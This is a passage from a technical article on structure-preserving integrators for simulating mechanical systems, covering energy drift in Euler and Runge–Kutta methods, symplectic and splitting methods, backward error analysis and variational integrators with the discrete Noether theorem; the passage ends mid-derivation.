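# Structure-preserving integrators: simulating motion without creating energy or momentum

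## Why a simulated motion gains or loses energy

A structure-preserving integrator is a rule for advancing a simulated mechanical system through time so that the computed steps themselves obey a law of mechanics, most often the conservation of energy or momentum. Astronomers use these integrators to simulate planets, and chemists use them to simulate atoms. Some of the simplest ones run inside the physics engines that roboticists use. The subject is part of a field of mathematics called geometric numerical integration.

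A simulator cannot follow a motion continuously, so it computes the state of the system at a series of moments separated by short intervals. The integrator is the rule that computes each state from the one before, and the time step, written h, is the interval of simulated time between them. Every practical integrator makes small errors. With some integrators, even in a simulation of a single mass on a spring, those errors add up to spurious energy, which is energy that no modelled force, motor or heat source supplied.

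### Energy and the equations of motion

A mass m moves along a line. Its position q is measured from a fixed point, its velocity is the rate at which q changes, and its momentum p is its mass times its velocity. The moving mass has kinetic energy p²/2m. If a spring of stiffness k pulls it towards q = 0, it also has potential energy kq²/2. The Hamiltonian H(q, p) is the sum of these two energies, written as a function of position and momentum.

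The Hamiltonian fixes the motion through a pair of rules, Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For the spring, the first equation gives a velocity of p/m and the second gives a force of −kq, which is Newton's law in a different notation. The pair (q, p) is a point in phase space, the space of all possible states, and that point traces a curve as the mass moves. The same is true of larger systems, which have more coordinates. A hundred atoms in three dimensions have 300 position coordinates and 300 momentum coordinates, so their phase space has 600 dimensions.

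A quantity is conserved if it keeps the same value along every such curve. Energy is conserved because, by the chain rule, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt), and substituting Hamilton's equations makes the two terms cancel. Cameron's *Symplectic Methods for Integrating Hamiltonian Systems* gives the proof for any number of coordinates. Friction or a motor would prevent the cancellation, since each changes the energy. Other quantities can also be conserved. For example, a planet circling a fixed sun keeps its angular momentum, the rotational counterpart of momentum.

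The cancellation holds on the exact curve. An integrator hops from point to point, and nothing in the proof covers the hops.

### One spring and three integrators

In units where the mass and the spring stiffness are both 1, the equation of motion is x″ = −x. This is equivalent to x′ = u and u′ = −x, where u is the velocity. The energy, (x² + u²)/2, is half the squared distance from the origin of the (x, u) plane. The true motion conserves energy, so it follows a circle around the origin, completing one turn every 2π units of time.

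The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, takes the present rates of change and assumes that they hold for the whole step:

x_new = x + hu and u_new = u − hx.

"Explicit" means that the formula uses only the present state. Squaring and adding the two lines gives x_new² + u_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + u²), because the cross terms cancel. So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h², whatever the step size, as Rees shows in the lecture notes *NSDE 1*. Geometrically, each step moves along the tangent to the circle and therefore ends outside it.

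With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1 percent per step, and each oscillation takes about 63 steps. After 1,000 steps, or 16 oscillations, the energy has grown by a factor of about 21,000 and the swing is 145 times too wide. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it. With h = 0.01, the energy grows by a factor of only 2.7 over 16 oscillations, but by a factor of 22,000 over 160.

Implicit Euler uses the rates of change at the end of the step:

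x_new = x + hu_new and u_new = u − hx_new.

The unknown new state now appears on both sides of the equations, so the program must solve for it, which in a realistic model means solving a set of nonlinear equations at every step. The algebra is the same as before with the old and new states exchanged, so each step divides the energy by 1 + h². After 1,000 steps at h = 0.1, the mass has almost stopped, with one part in 21,000 of its energy left.

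The semi-implicit rule, also called symplectic Euler, differs from explicit Euler by one symbol. It updates the velocity first and then moves the mass with the new velocity:

u_new = u − hx and x_new = x + hu_new.

The semi-implicit rule requires no equation solving and no extra force calculation. If the mass starts at rest at x = 1 with h = 0.1, the first step loses 1 percent of the energy, the same as implicit Euler to four decimal places. The loss grows for a while, but the energy recovers and slightly overshoots its starting value as the mass crosses the centre and moves out the other side. However long the run lasts, the energy stays between 95 and just over 105 percent of its starting value, because the rule exactly conserves a slightly altered energy function, the modified Hamiltonian. The energy stays bounded only for steps below 2 in these units; above that, the semi-implicit rule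 blows up too.

MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics, does not offer explicit Euler. According to the *Computation* chapter of its documentation, this is because the semi-implicit form is "strictly better" and standard in physics simulation.

The same pattern appears in systems more complicated than a spring. *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, simulated the sun and the five outer planets (including Pluto) over 200,000 days. With explicit Euler and a 10-day step, the planets gained energy and spiralled outwards until Jupiter came close to Saturn. With implicit Euler and the same step, first Jupiter and then Saturn fell into the sun and flew off into the distance. Semi-implicit Euler gave qualitatively correct orbits with a 100-day step.

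### Stiffness, and why anyone uses implicit Euler

Despite that record, implicit Euler is still used for stiff systems. Oblapenko's working definition in *Lecture 05* is that a system is stiff when stability requires a much smaller step than accuracy does. Typically, something in the system could change very fast, even if it is barely moving at the moment.

Fjordholm (2022), in *Lecture notes for MAT3440*, simulates a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 1,000 with heavy friction. The motion combines two decays, one that takes about one unit of time and one that is a thousand times faster. He started the mass so that only the slow decay was present and used a step of 0.25, which is small enough to follow it. Explicit Euler tracked the right answer until about t = 9, then grew to values around 100 million. Rounding errors had introduced a small amount of the fast decay, which explicit Euler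 multiplies by 249 in magnitude at every step of that size. It would have needed a step of 0.002 or less to remain stable. Implicit Euler worked well with a step of 0.25.

Implicit Euler's damping makes it a poor choice for simulating planets, but the method also stays stable when a system has many stiff parts, as simulated machines do. Engineers often find it more acceptable for a simulation to lose some energy than for its values to grow without bound.

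### Why higher order does not remove drift

People usually judge an integrator by its order of accuracy. For a method of order p with a small step size h, the error in each step is roughly proportional to h^(p+1). Covering a fixed span of time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the accumulated error is roughly proportional to h^p. Halving the step size of a fourth-order method therefore cuts the accumulated error by a factor of about 16.

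All three rules above have order 1, yet one gains energy without limit, one loses nearly all of it and one does neither. Order doesn't capture this difference because it describes how the error changes as h shrinks over a fixed time span, whereas someone running a simulation usually fixes h and lets the time grow. The standard error bounds are weak for long runs. In Fjordholm's proof for the Euler methods, the constant in front of h grows exponentially with the length of the run, and it is about 10⁴³ for one stiff example lasting a single unit of time.

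Even tiny energy errors add up over a long run if they always have the same sign, because they never cancel. The result is energy drift, a steady gain or loss rather than a fluctuation that stays within limits. Runge–Kutta methods, the most common higher-order family, evaluate the forces several times within each step and combine the results. *ODE Integrators II*, a set of University of Arizona course notes, lists the factor by which these methods multiply a solution in one step. The energy change on the unit oscillator follows directly from this factor.

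| Integrator | Order | Energy after one step | Energy after 1,000 steps at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 | × (1 + h²) | × 21,000 |
| Implicit Euler | 1 | ÷ (1 + h²) | ÷ 21,000 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 1 | rises or falls | within about 5% of the start |
| Runge–Kutta, second order | 2 | × (1 + h⁴/4) | × 1.025 |
| Runge–Kutta, fourth order | 4 | × (1 − h⁶/72 + h⁸/576) | × 0.999986 |

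Raising the order makes the error per step much smaller, but the error still has the same sign at every step. The second-order method always gains energy, while the fourth-order method always loses it at any step size small enough to be stable. Ősi (2026), in *Symplectic Numerical Methods for Hamiltonian Systems*, ran the fourth-order method on this same oscillator with h = 0.5 up to t = 30,000, and the computed motion spiralled into the origin. The formula in the table gives a consistent result, with about three millionths of the energy left after those 60,000 steps. The Störmer–Verlet method, a second-order relative of semi-implicit Euler, stayed on a closed orbit throughout.

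In *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003) followed a planet on an elongated orbit with Störmer–Verlet and with a Runge–Kutta method of the same order. From their starting point, the two methods give the same first step. Over a longer run, the Runge–Kutta orbit deteriorated badly, while the Störmer–Verlet orbit did not.

High-order methods can still be a good choice despite their drift. At h = 0.1, the fourth-order method takes about 59,000 oscillations to lose 5 percent of the energy, while semi-implicit Euler's energy is off by roughly that much within the first oscillation. For a short simulation, the drift may never matter. MuJoCo's developers found fourth-order Runge–Kutta clearly better than their single-step methods on energy-conserving systems, even after they cut the single-step methods' time step by a factor of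 four to equalise the amount of computation. One of their test models, a complicated pendulum, diverges quickly under their default Euler method but conserves energy well under Runge–Kutta. The result for semi-implicit Euler on a spring does not automatically carry over to linked bodies, where some of the forces depend on velocity.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

When people call a simulation "accurate" or "stable", they may mean that it stays near the true path, that it conserves some quantity, or that it never creates energy. An integrator can do one of these without doing the others.

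The hardest thing for an integrator to do over a long simulation is stay near the true path. For a single planet on an elliptical orbit, *Examples and Numerical Experiments* reports that the energy error stays bounded under semi-implicit Euler, but the position error grows in proportion to time. Under explicit Euler, the energy error grows in proportion to time and the position error in proportion to time squared. In the paper's tests of chaotic motion, the position error grew exponentially for every method, including Störmer–Verlet. No integrator can be expected to show where each body would really be after a long simulation of a chaotic system.

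A method can conserve a quantity and still compute the wrong path. The implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates the rates of change at the average of the old and new states, conserves the oscillator's energy exactly at any step size. But with h = 1 it advances the motion by 0.927 radians per step instead of 1. After 43 steps the energy is still exact, but the mass is about half a cycle behind, on the opposite side of its rest position from where it should be. The same textbook chapter gives a less artificial example, a chain of alternating soft and stiff springs. At a large step size, the total energy stayed bounded over very long runs, but the stiff springs' oscillations did not match the true ones. A method may also conserve one quantity better than another. On the elliptical orbit, semi-implicit Euler conserves angular momentum exactly but energy only approximately.

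A method that never creates energy may still lose it. Implicit Euler never creates energy on the spring, but it fails both other aims. Semi-implicit Euler does create energy, which rises to about 5 percent above its starting value in every cycle before falling back. Implicit Euler can also create energy in some systems. It is guaranteed not to when the energy is a bowl-shaped (convex) function of the state, which is true for a spring but not for gravity.

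This one-sided requirement is often the relevant one for machines with friction, because their energy should fall rather than stay constant. Including friction in the model does not guarantee that the simulated energy will fall. Fjordholm simulated a damped spring with a stiffness of 10 and a time step of 0.25. The true oscillation dies away, but the momentum computed with explicit Euler grew into the thousands.

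Engineers often design a robot's control strategy with an optimizer, which runs the simulator repeatedly and keeps whatever scores well. The score does not distinguish energy supplied by a motor from energy created by the integrator's errors. The optimizer can therefore select a behaviour that exploits a flaw a person would notice and discard, as happened with evolved virtual creatures that gained energy from simulation errors.

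## Symplectic methods and the nearby energy they conserve

Semi-implicit Euler takes no more computation than explicit Euler, but it keeps a spring's energy within limits because it preserves area in the plane of position and momentum, as the exact motion does. When it advances every state in a small patch of that plane by one step, the patch's area stays the same. On the unit oscillator, explicit Euler multiplies that area by 1 + h², and implicit Euler divides it by the same factor.

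### The symplectic condition

An integrator is a map Φ that takes the old state (q, p) to the new one. Its Jacobian Φ′ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, and it describes how one step stretches and shears a tiny patch of states. The map is symplectic if, at every state,

Φ′ᵀ J Φ′ = J, with J = [0, I; −I, 0],

where I is the identity matrix and the semicolon separates the rows of J. For one position and one momentum, this condition reduces to det Φ′ = 1, which means that the map preserves area. In larger systems, a two-dimensional patch of states casts a shadow on each plane formed by a position and its own momentum. Give each shadow's area a plus or minus sign according to its orientation, and add them up. A symplectic map may change the individual areas, but it preserves the sum.

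Poincaré proved in 1899 that the exact motion of any Hamiltonian system is symplectic. *Symplectic Integration of Hamiltonian Systems*, a chapter of the textbook by Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, also proves the converse, that every continuous symplectic motion is generated by some energy function, at least locally. So the motion computed by a symplectic integrator might come from an energy function slightly different from the intended one.

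Semi-implicit Euler satisfies the condition whenever the energy is separable, meaning that H = T(p) + U(q), with the kinetic energy depending only on momentum and the potential energy only on position. One step is then

p_new = p − h∇U(q) and q_new = q + h∇T(p_new).

The first half, often called the kick, changes the momentum by an amount that depends only on position. Its Jacobian is A = [I, 0; −hS, I], where S is the matrix of second derivatives of U. Multiplying out AᵀJA gives J plus a block h(Sᵀ − S) in the upper left corner. S is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, so this block is zero. The same calculation works for the second half, the drift, with T in place of U. By the chain rule, applying two symplectic maps in succession gives another symplectic map, so the full step is symplectic. The proof requires the force to come from a potential energy, since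 otherwise S need not be symmetric.

### Störmer–Verlet by splitting

The kick is the exact motion of a system whose total energy is U, and the drift is the exact motion of one whose total energy is T. The only error comes from applying them in turn instead of simultaneously. Methods built this way are called splitting methods, and they are symplectic because each piece is symplectic.

Störmer–Verlet arranges the pieces symmetrically, with half a kick, a full drift and another half kick:

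p_half = p − (h/2)∇U(q),
q_new = q + h∇T(p_half),
p_new = p_half − (h/2)∇U(q_new).

A step with −h exactly undoes a step with h. This symmetry removes the leading error term and raises the order from 1 to 2. The closing half kick of one step uses the same force as the opening half kick of the next, so the method still needs only one force calculation per step. Merging those two half kicks gives semi-implicit Euler with the momenta recorded half a step away from the positions.

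Hairer and colleagues trace the method to Newton's *Principia* of 1687, where a planet drifts in a straight line, receives a kick towards the sun and drifts again. Newton used the construction to prove that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

### What symplectic Euler conserves on a spring

For the unit oscillator, symplectic Euler is p_new = p − hq and q_new = q + hp_new. It exactly conserves

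C = p² + q² − hpq.

We can check this by evaluating C at the new state. The two terms that contain q_new sum to q_new(q_new − hp_new), which is q_new·q, or q² + hp_new·q. Adding p_new² gives q² + p_new(p_new + hq). Since p_new + hq is the old p, the total is q² + p_new·p. Substituting p_new = p − hq gives p² + q² − hpq, which is C at the old state.

The computed points therefore lie on an ellipse instead of a circle. The magnitude of pq never exceeds the true energy E = (p² + q²)/2, so E always lies between C/(2 + h) and C/(2 − h). A mass released from rest at q = 1 has C = 1 and E = 1/2, which at h = 0.1 gives the band described earlier, about 5 percent either side. If the mass starts at the ellipse's lowest-energy point, its energy can rise by 10.5 percent, but the band is the same.

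At h = 2, the conserved quantity is (p − q)², and the ellipse becomes a pair of parallel lines. For h > 2, the curves are hyperbolas. The integrator still conserves C, but C no longer confines the motion, and the computed state diverges. For a spring of angular frequency ω, the stability limit is hω = 2.

C determines the shape of the path but not the speed along it. *Non-unique Hamiltonians for Discrete Symplectic Dynamics* (Ni, Zhao and Hu, 2024) derives the full modified Hamiltonian, which is C multiplied by arccos(1 − h²/2) / (h√(4 − h²)). At h = 0.1, the computed oscillation runs about 0.04 percent fast, so after about 1,200 oscillations it is half a cycle ahead of the true one.

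### Backward error analysis

Few systems have a conserved quantity that anyone can write down so neatly. The general method, backward error analysis, looks for a different equation of motion whose exact solution passes through the computed states. Let the intended equation be y′ = f(y), where y stands for all the positions and momenta. The modified equation has the form

y′ = f(y) + hf₂(y) + h²f₃(y) + …

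We can find the unknown terms in the modified equation, ẏ = f + hf₂ + h²f₃ + …, by expanding both its solution over a time h and the integrator's step in powers of h, then matching coefficients. The h² terms agree if f₂ = D₂ − ½f′f, where D₂ is the coefficient of h² in the integrator's step. Matching higher powers of h gives each later term from the earlier ones.

Explicit Euler has no h² term, so D₂ = 0. On the unit oscillator, its modified equation begins

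q′ = p + (h/2)q and p′ = −q + (h/2)p.

The extra terms push the state outwards, like friction with the wrong sign. They make the energy grow as e^(ht). At h = 0.1 that is a factor of about 22,000 by t = 100, close to the 21,000 that explicit Euler actually produces. For symplectic Euler the same recipe gives

q′ = p − (h/2)q and p′ = −q + (h/2)p.

Here one extra term shrinks q and the other stretches p. With these terms, the equations are Hamilton's equations for the energy p²/2 + q²/2 − hpq/2, which is half of C.

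Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, gives the corresponding series for a unit mass in any potential U:

H̃ = p²/2 + U − (h/2)U′p + (h²/12)(U′² + U″p²) + …

He tested it on a mass in a double well, a potential with two valleys, using a fairly large step of 0.3. The explicit Euler solution spiralled outwards, while the symplectic Euler solution stayed on a closed curve. In both cases, the first few terms of the modified equation closely reproduced the computed points.

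The modified equation of a symplectic method is always Hamiltonian, which can be proved term by term. Suppose the terms up to f_N all come from energy functions. Then the exact motion of the equation truncated after f_N is symplectic, and so is the integrator's step. The two maps differ, to leading order, by h^(N+1)f_(N+1), so the symplectic condition implies that the matrix Jf′_(N+1) is symmetric. Jf_(N+1) is therefore the gradient of some function, at least on a region without holes, which means f_(N+1) also comes from an energy function. Reich (1999), in *Backward Error Analysis for Numerical Integrators*, showed that the same argument covers other structure. For example, if an integrator conserves angular momentum exactly, so does every truncation of its modified equation.

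#### Why the series must stop

The oscillator's series converges for every h below 2, but in general the series diverges. Hairer and colleagues show why with the example of a mass pushed by a force that depends only on time. The term containing h^(2k) also contains the 2k-th derivative of the force, and such derivatives typically grow like (2k)!/R^(2k), where R is a constant of the problem. The terms shrink until 2k reaches about 2πR/h, then grow without limit because of the factorial.

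An exact modified Hamiltonian need not exist, so a better way of summing the series would not help in general. Bronasco and Modin (2026), in *Backward error analysis for matrix discretizations of 2-D Euler equations*, explain that some symplectic maps, including some that barely move the state, are not the exact motion of any fixed equation over one step.

The remedy is to cut off the series near its smallest term, which means keeping a number of terms proportional to 1/h. One step of the integrator then differs from the solution of the truncated equation by an exponentially small amount, of size e^(−γ/(ωh)) apart from constant factors, where γ depends only on the integrator and ω is related to the highest frequency in the motion.

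The energy bound follows in three moves. The truncated equation conserves H̃ exactly, so one step of the integrator can change H̃ only by the exponentially small mismatch. Over n steps these changes add up to at most n times that amount. And H̃ differs from the true energy H by an amount proportional to h^r, where r is the order of the method. Together these give

|H(yₙ) − H(y₀)| ≤ Ch^r for all times up to e^(γ/(2ωh)).

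Halving the step squares the length of time the bound covers. In practice, rounding error usually becomes the larger problem well before that time ends, as Bronasco and Modin note.

These theorems explain why the energy does not drift, but they are a poor guide to choosing the step h because their guarantees are much weaker than the behaviour seen in simulations. Suppose the state changes at a rate of at most M within a distance R of the region of interest, so the shortest time it could take to travel that distance is R/M. In Reich's version, the exponential factor falls below 1/e only when h is below about R/(815M), and he calls his constants "rather pessimistic". The corresponding theorem in Hairer and colleagues, applied to Störmer–Verlet, requires h below about R/(56M).

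### What the bound requires

The system must be Hamiltonian, with no friction or motors, and the integrator must be symplectic. The theorem has four further hypotheses.

The exponential bound requires the energy H to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. If H is only smooth, the bound is weaker. For Störmer–Verlet, Hairer and colleagues prove that the energy error is at most Ch² + C_N·h^N·t for times up to h^(−N), where C_N depends on derivatives of H up to order N + 1. If H has only a few derivatives, the series for the nearby energy has only a few usable terms. This happens with stiff contact springs at the moment of touch.

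The step size h must stay fixed because H̃ depends on it. Changing the step changes the function that the integrator conserves, and repeated changes can make the true energy drift up or down.

The computed motion must remain in a bounded region where H and its derivatives are also bounded. Near-conservation of H̃ sometimes ensures this, as for a mass in a bowl-shaped potential, which cannot go far without gaining energy. It is not enough under gravity, because two point masses can come arbitrarily close while their total energy stays the same. The forces and their derivatives then grow without limit, and so do the constants in the bound. *Structure-Preserving Integrators for Locally Conformally Symplectic Systems* (2026), which extends these methods to systems that are Hamiltonian only patch by patch, also assumes an analytic energy, a small step and a trajectory confined to a fixed bounded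 region.

Simulations of fluids and other continuous media replace the medium with a finite set of variables, and the constants in the energy bound can grow uncontrollably as the number of variables increases. Bronasco and Modin avoided this growth for an ideal fluid on the surface of a sphere, representing the fluid's state by an n × n matrix. Their energy bound does not depend on n, provided the time step shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

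Lastly, the step multiplied by the highest frequency, hω, must be small. Many simulations break this condition deliberately.

### Steps too large for the theory

Hairer's *Long-time integration of non-stiff and oscillatory Hamiltonian systems* gives the energy error of Störmer–Verlet as a steady part of size (ωh)² plus a possible drift of size tω(ωh)^(2N+1), where N sets how many terms of the series are kept. If ωh is 0.1, each extra term can cut the possible drift by a factor of about 100. If ωh is near 1, extra terms don't reduce it, and the bound gives no information about long runs. Molecular simulations routinely use ωh of about 1/2.

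Störmer–Verlet often behaves well there anyway. Hairer simulated the chain of soft and stiff springs from the previous section, with ω = 50 for the stiff ones, over 20,000 units of time. At hω = 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the energy error stayed bounded and shrank with the step size. At hω = 1.95, just inside the stability limit, the error was very large but still did not drift.

A different technique, the modulated Fourier expansion, explains this result. It writes the computed motion as a slow part plus fast oscillations whose amplitudes change slowly:

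qₙ = y(t) + Σ z_k(t)e^(ikω̃t), with t = nh.

Störmer–Verlet makes the stiff spring oscillate at the frequency ω̃ given by sin(hω̃/2) = hω/2, instead of at ω. Because the expansion treats this fast oscillation separately, only y and the amplitudes z_k have to vary slowly compared with h. As *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry* (2017) explains, the amplitudes obey a larger system of equations with its own Lagrangian or Hamiltonian structure. That system has nearly conserved quantities, and joining the estimates from many short intervals shows that they remain nearly conserved over long times.

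For the spring chain, the nearly conserved quantity is the true energy plus ½γ times the squared velocity at which the stiff springs stretch, where γ = (hω/2)² / (1 − (hω/2)²). γ is 0.07 at hω = 0.5 but 19 at hω = 1.95, which explains the large but steady error.

This theory also requires that the high frequency come from linear springs and stay constant, and that the fast oscillations start with limited energy. To avoid resonance, the step h must not be close to a simple fraction of the fast period 2π/ω̃. *Long-term analysis of numerical integrators for oscillatory Hamiltonian systems* (2014) proves similar results under much weaker non-resonance conditions.

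Neither theory covers Hairer's last example, 100 particles in a plane that attract one another at a distance and repel strongly at close range. Their highest frequencies were just under 25 and changed constantly. Störmer–Verlet conserved energy well at h = 0.04, where hω is about 1, but the energy error grew out of control at h = 0.06, where hω is about 1.5. Hairer wrote that the good behaviour was still unexplained. *Long-time analysis of extended RKN integrators for Hamiltonian systems* (2018) takes a step towards the particle problem by treating a much simpler case, a single high frequency that changes with the solution.

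### Linked bodies and a changing mass matrix

Robotics simulators often describe a machine by its joint angles q. The kinetic energy is then ½vᵀM(q)v, where v holds the joint velocities and M(q) is the mass matrix. The matrix depends on the pose because, for example, an outstretched arm is harder to swing from the shoulder than a folded one. The momentum is p = M(q)v, and the Hamiltonian is

H = ½pᵀM(q)⁻¹p + U(q).

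This energy is not separable, because position appears in the kinetic part. Symplectic Euler still exists for such systems, in the form

p_new = p − h ∂H/∂q(p_new, q) and q_new = q + h ∂H/∂p(p_new, q).

*Symplectic Integration of Hamiltonian Systems* proves that this rule is symplectic for every smooth H, a result that de Vogelaere obtained in 1956. But p_new now appears on both sides of the first equation, so in general the program must solve for it. In a few systems, the program can compute p_new directly. For a pendulum on a spring, described by its length and angle, it can update the angular momentum first and then use the new value to update the radial momentum.

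Semi-implicit Euler in a joint-coordinate simulator is a different rule. According to the *Numerical Methods Primer* in the documentation for DART, a robotics simulator, the simulator computes the joint accelerations from the present state, updates the velocities, applies any constraint impulses, and then updates the positions. The accelerations include velocity-dependent terms that arise because M changes with the pose, and the simulator evaluates those terms at the old velocity.

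A single joint with inertia m(q) is enough to show the consequence. With no constraints, one step multiplies areas in the (q, p) plane by

[m(q_new)/m(q)] × [1 − h·m′(q)v/m(q)].

If m is constant, this factor is exactly 1 and the rule is symplectic. Otherwise the terms proportional to h cancel, but in general a term proportional to h² remains.

That remainder can make the energy drift. Applying the recipe for the modified equation to this rule gives, to leading order in h, an energy change over one full back-and-forth swing of

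ΔE ≈ −(h/6) ∮ m″(q)v⁴ dt,

where the integral runs over the swing. The integrand need not change sign, so the errors need not cancel. Take a crank with inertia 2 + cos q and a spring of stiffness 3 that pulls it towards q = 0. If it swings one radian either way and h = 0.01, it gains about 0.25 percent of its energy per swing, although the model contains no motor. With inertia 2 − cos q, it would lose energy instead. A smaller step reduces the drift only in proportion to h.

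One way to restore symplecticity is to solve the implicit rule accurately. Gajdoš, Brichta and Kučera (2026), in *Symplectic Error of Implicit Symplectic Integrators*, studied solving it by fixed-point iteration, which repeatedly substitutes the latest estimate of p_new into the right-hand side. After a fixed number K of iterations, the step misses the symplectic condition by an amount proportional to h^(K+1). A single iteration makes the rule explicit and leaves an error proportional to h², as in the single-joint example.

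Another approach avoids the equation solving by simulating two copies of the system. Pairing the positions of each copy with the momenta of the other splits the combined energy into parts that the program can advance explicitly. In the first such method, due to Pihajoki, the copies tend to drift apart. *Explicit symplectic approximation of nonseparable Hamiltonians* (2016) adds a spring-like energy that binds them together and proves good long-time behaviour. However, the combined step is symplectic only in the doubled phase space. *Preservation of Quadratic Invariants by Semiexplicit Symplectic Integrators for Non-separable Hamiltonian Systems* (2022) makes the method symplectic in the original phase space by projecting the two copies back onto each other at every step, but the projection reintroduces some equation solving.

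## Variational integrators, momentum conservation and optimal control

A variational integrator is a symplectic integrator derived from the action, a single number assigned to a whole path, rather than from the equations of motion. The derivation needs only formulas for the kinetic and potential energy, so it works as readily for linked bodies as for a mass on a spring. If a symmetry of the system leaves the discrete Lagrangian, which approximates the action over one time step, unchanged, the integrator conserves the matching momentum exactly, however large the time step.

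### From the action to a time step

The Lagrangian L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, written as a function of position q and velocity v. The action of a path is the integral of L along it:

S = ∫ L(q, v) dt.

Among all the paths that join two given positions in a given time, the system follows one for which small changes leave the action unchanged to first order. This is the principle of stationary action, and it leads to the Euler–Lagrange equations, d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q. For a mass m in a potential U, they reduce to Newton's law, mq″ = −U′(q).

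Most integrators start from these equations and approximate them. A variational integrator approximates the action first. Suppose the simulation visits the positions q₀, q₁, …, q_N. The discrete Lagrangian L_d(q_k, q_{k+1}) estimates the action over one step from the positions at its two ends, and the discrete action is the sum of these estimates:

S_d = L_d(q₀, q₁) + L_d(q₁, q₂) + … + L_d(q_{N−1}, q_N).

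Now hold q₀ and q_N still and move one position q_k in between. It appears in only two terms, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. The discrete action is stationary when the two resulting changes cancel:

D₂L_d(q_{k−1}, q_k) + D₁L_d(q_k, q_{k+1}) = 0,

where D₁ and D₂ are the derivatives with respect to the first and second positions. These are the discrete Euler–Lagrange equations. Given two successive positions, the program solves them for the next one.

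For a mass in a potential, the simplest estimate assumes a constant velocity over the step and averages the potential energy at its ends:

L_d(q₀, q₁) = m(q₁ − q₀)²/(2h) − (h/2)[U(q₀) + U(q₁)].

Differentiating and collecting terms gives

m(q_{k+1} − 2q_k + q_{k−1})/h² = −U′(q_k),

which is Störmer–Verlet written in positions alone. Evaluating the potential at the midpoint (q₀ + q₁)/2 gives the implicit midpoint rule instead, as Ober-Blöbaum and Saake (2015) note in *Construction and analysis of higher order Galerkin variational integrators*.

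Evaluating the whole Lagrangian at the start of the step gives symplectic Euler. For a joint whose inertia depends on its angle, this gives the implicit form of symplectic Euler, because the derivative of the inertia enters the equation for the new velocity. The crank in the previous section, which gained 0.25 percent of its energy per swing under the usual semi-implicit rule, has no such steady gain under the variational version.

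### Why the result is always symplectic

The discrete Lagrangian also defines the momentum at each end of a step:

p₀ = −D₁L_d(q₀, q₁) and p₁ = D₂L_d(q₀, q₁).

The discrete Euler–Lagrange equations require the momentum at the end of one step to equal the momentum at the start of the next. For Störmer–Verlet, the two formulas reproduce the half kick, drift and half kick.

If the two positions change slightly, L_d changes by p₁·dq₁ − p₀·dq₀. Take a closed loop of starting states and advance each of them by one step. On a trip around the loop, L_d returns to its original value, so its total change is zero and

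∮ p₁·dq₁ = ∮ p₀·dq₀.

Apart from its overall sign, this integral is the sum of signed areas that a symplectic map preserves, so the step is symplectic.

This argument requires only that L_d be smooth and that the program can solve the first formula for q₁. L_d does not have to be a good approximation, so a crude discrete Lagrangian still gives a symplectic integrator, but one that computes the wrong motion.

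Accuracy depends on how close L_d is to the exact discrete Lagrangian, which is the action along the true path between the two positions. Leok and Shingel (2011), in *General Techniques for Constructing Variational Integrators*, state the rule: if L_d is correct to within an error proportional to h^(p+1), the integrator has order p. For the unit oscillator, the exact function is

[(q₀² + q₁²) cos h − 2q₀q₁] / (2 sin h).

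Setting p₀ = −D₁L_d gives q₁ = q₀ cos h + p₀ sin h, which is the exact motion. Few other systems have such a formula.

Higher-order methods represent the path within a step by a polynomial and estimate the integral from values at several points. Ober-Blöbaum and Saake tested many combinations on an oscillator and a planetary orbit. Their results indicated, without a general proof, that a polynomial of degree s and an integration formula of order u give an integrator whose order is the smaller of 2s and u. For example, a parabola with Simpson's rule gives order 4. *Simpson variational integrator for non-separable nonlinear mechanical systems* (2025) applies Simpson's rule to a spinning top with three degrees of freedom, whose kinetic energy depends on its orientation. The resulting equations are implicit, so the extra accuracy requires solving nonlinear equations at every step.

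Some Hamiltonian systems have no usable Lagrangian. For example, when H = qp, the velocity equals q regardless of the momentum, and the corresponding Lagrangian is zero everywhere. In *Discrete Hamiltonian Variational Integrators*, Leok and Zhang (2010) handle such cases by building the step from the old position and the new momentum instead of from two positions.

### The discrete Noether theorem

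In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of the action has a corresponding conserved quantity. If shifting an entire system in some direction leaves the action unchanged, the system conserves momentum in that direction. If rotating the system about an axis leaves the action unchanged, it conserves angular momentum about that axis.

The discrete version has a short proof. Let a symmetry move each position q in the direction ξ(q), and suppose that L_d keeps its value when the symmetry moves both of its positions together. Then the rate of change of L_d under that movement is zero:

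D₁L_d(q₀, q₁)·ξ(q₀) + D₂L_d(q₀, q₁)·ξ(q₁) = 0.

The definitions of momentum turn this into

p₁·ξ(q₁) = p₀·ξ(q₀).

The quantity p·ξ(q) is therefore the same at both ends of the step. Each step starts with the momentum the previous one ended with, so p·ξ(q) stays the same for the whole run. The proof does not require h to be small.

For a sideways shift of several bodies, ξ is the same for every body, and p·ξ is the total momentum in that direction. A rotation in the plane moves a point (x, y) in the direction (−y, x), so the conserved quantity is the angular momentum, xp_y − yp_x.

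#### A central force

A planet moves under a force that points towards a fixed sun, so its potential energy depends only on its distance from the sun. The Störmer–Verlet discrete Lagrangian depends only on the length of q₁ − q₀ and the distances of q₀ and q₁ from the sun. Rotating both positions about the sun by the same angle changes none of these, so Störmer–Verlet conserves angular momentum exactly.

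Kicks and drifts both leave the planet's angular momentum unchanged, because a kick changes the momentum only along the line to the sun and a drift moves the planet in the direction of its momentum. This is also why Newton's construction sweeps out equal areas.

Now make one careless change and evaluate the potential at the old x and the new y:

L_d = m|q₁ − q₀|²/(2h) − hU(x₀, y₁).

This is still a consistent first-order approximation, and the integrator is still symplectic. It moves the planet in y, applies the kick, and then moves it in x. But turning q₀ and q₁ together does not turn the mixed point (x₀, y₁) in the same way, so L_d is no longer symmetric. Over one step, the angular momentum changes by

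(h/m)(p_{x,1}p_{y,1} − p_{x,0}p_{y,0}).

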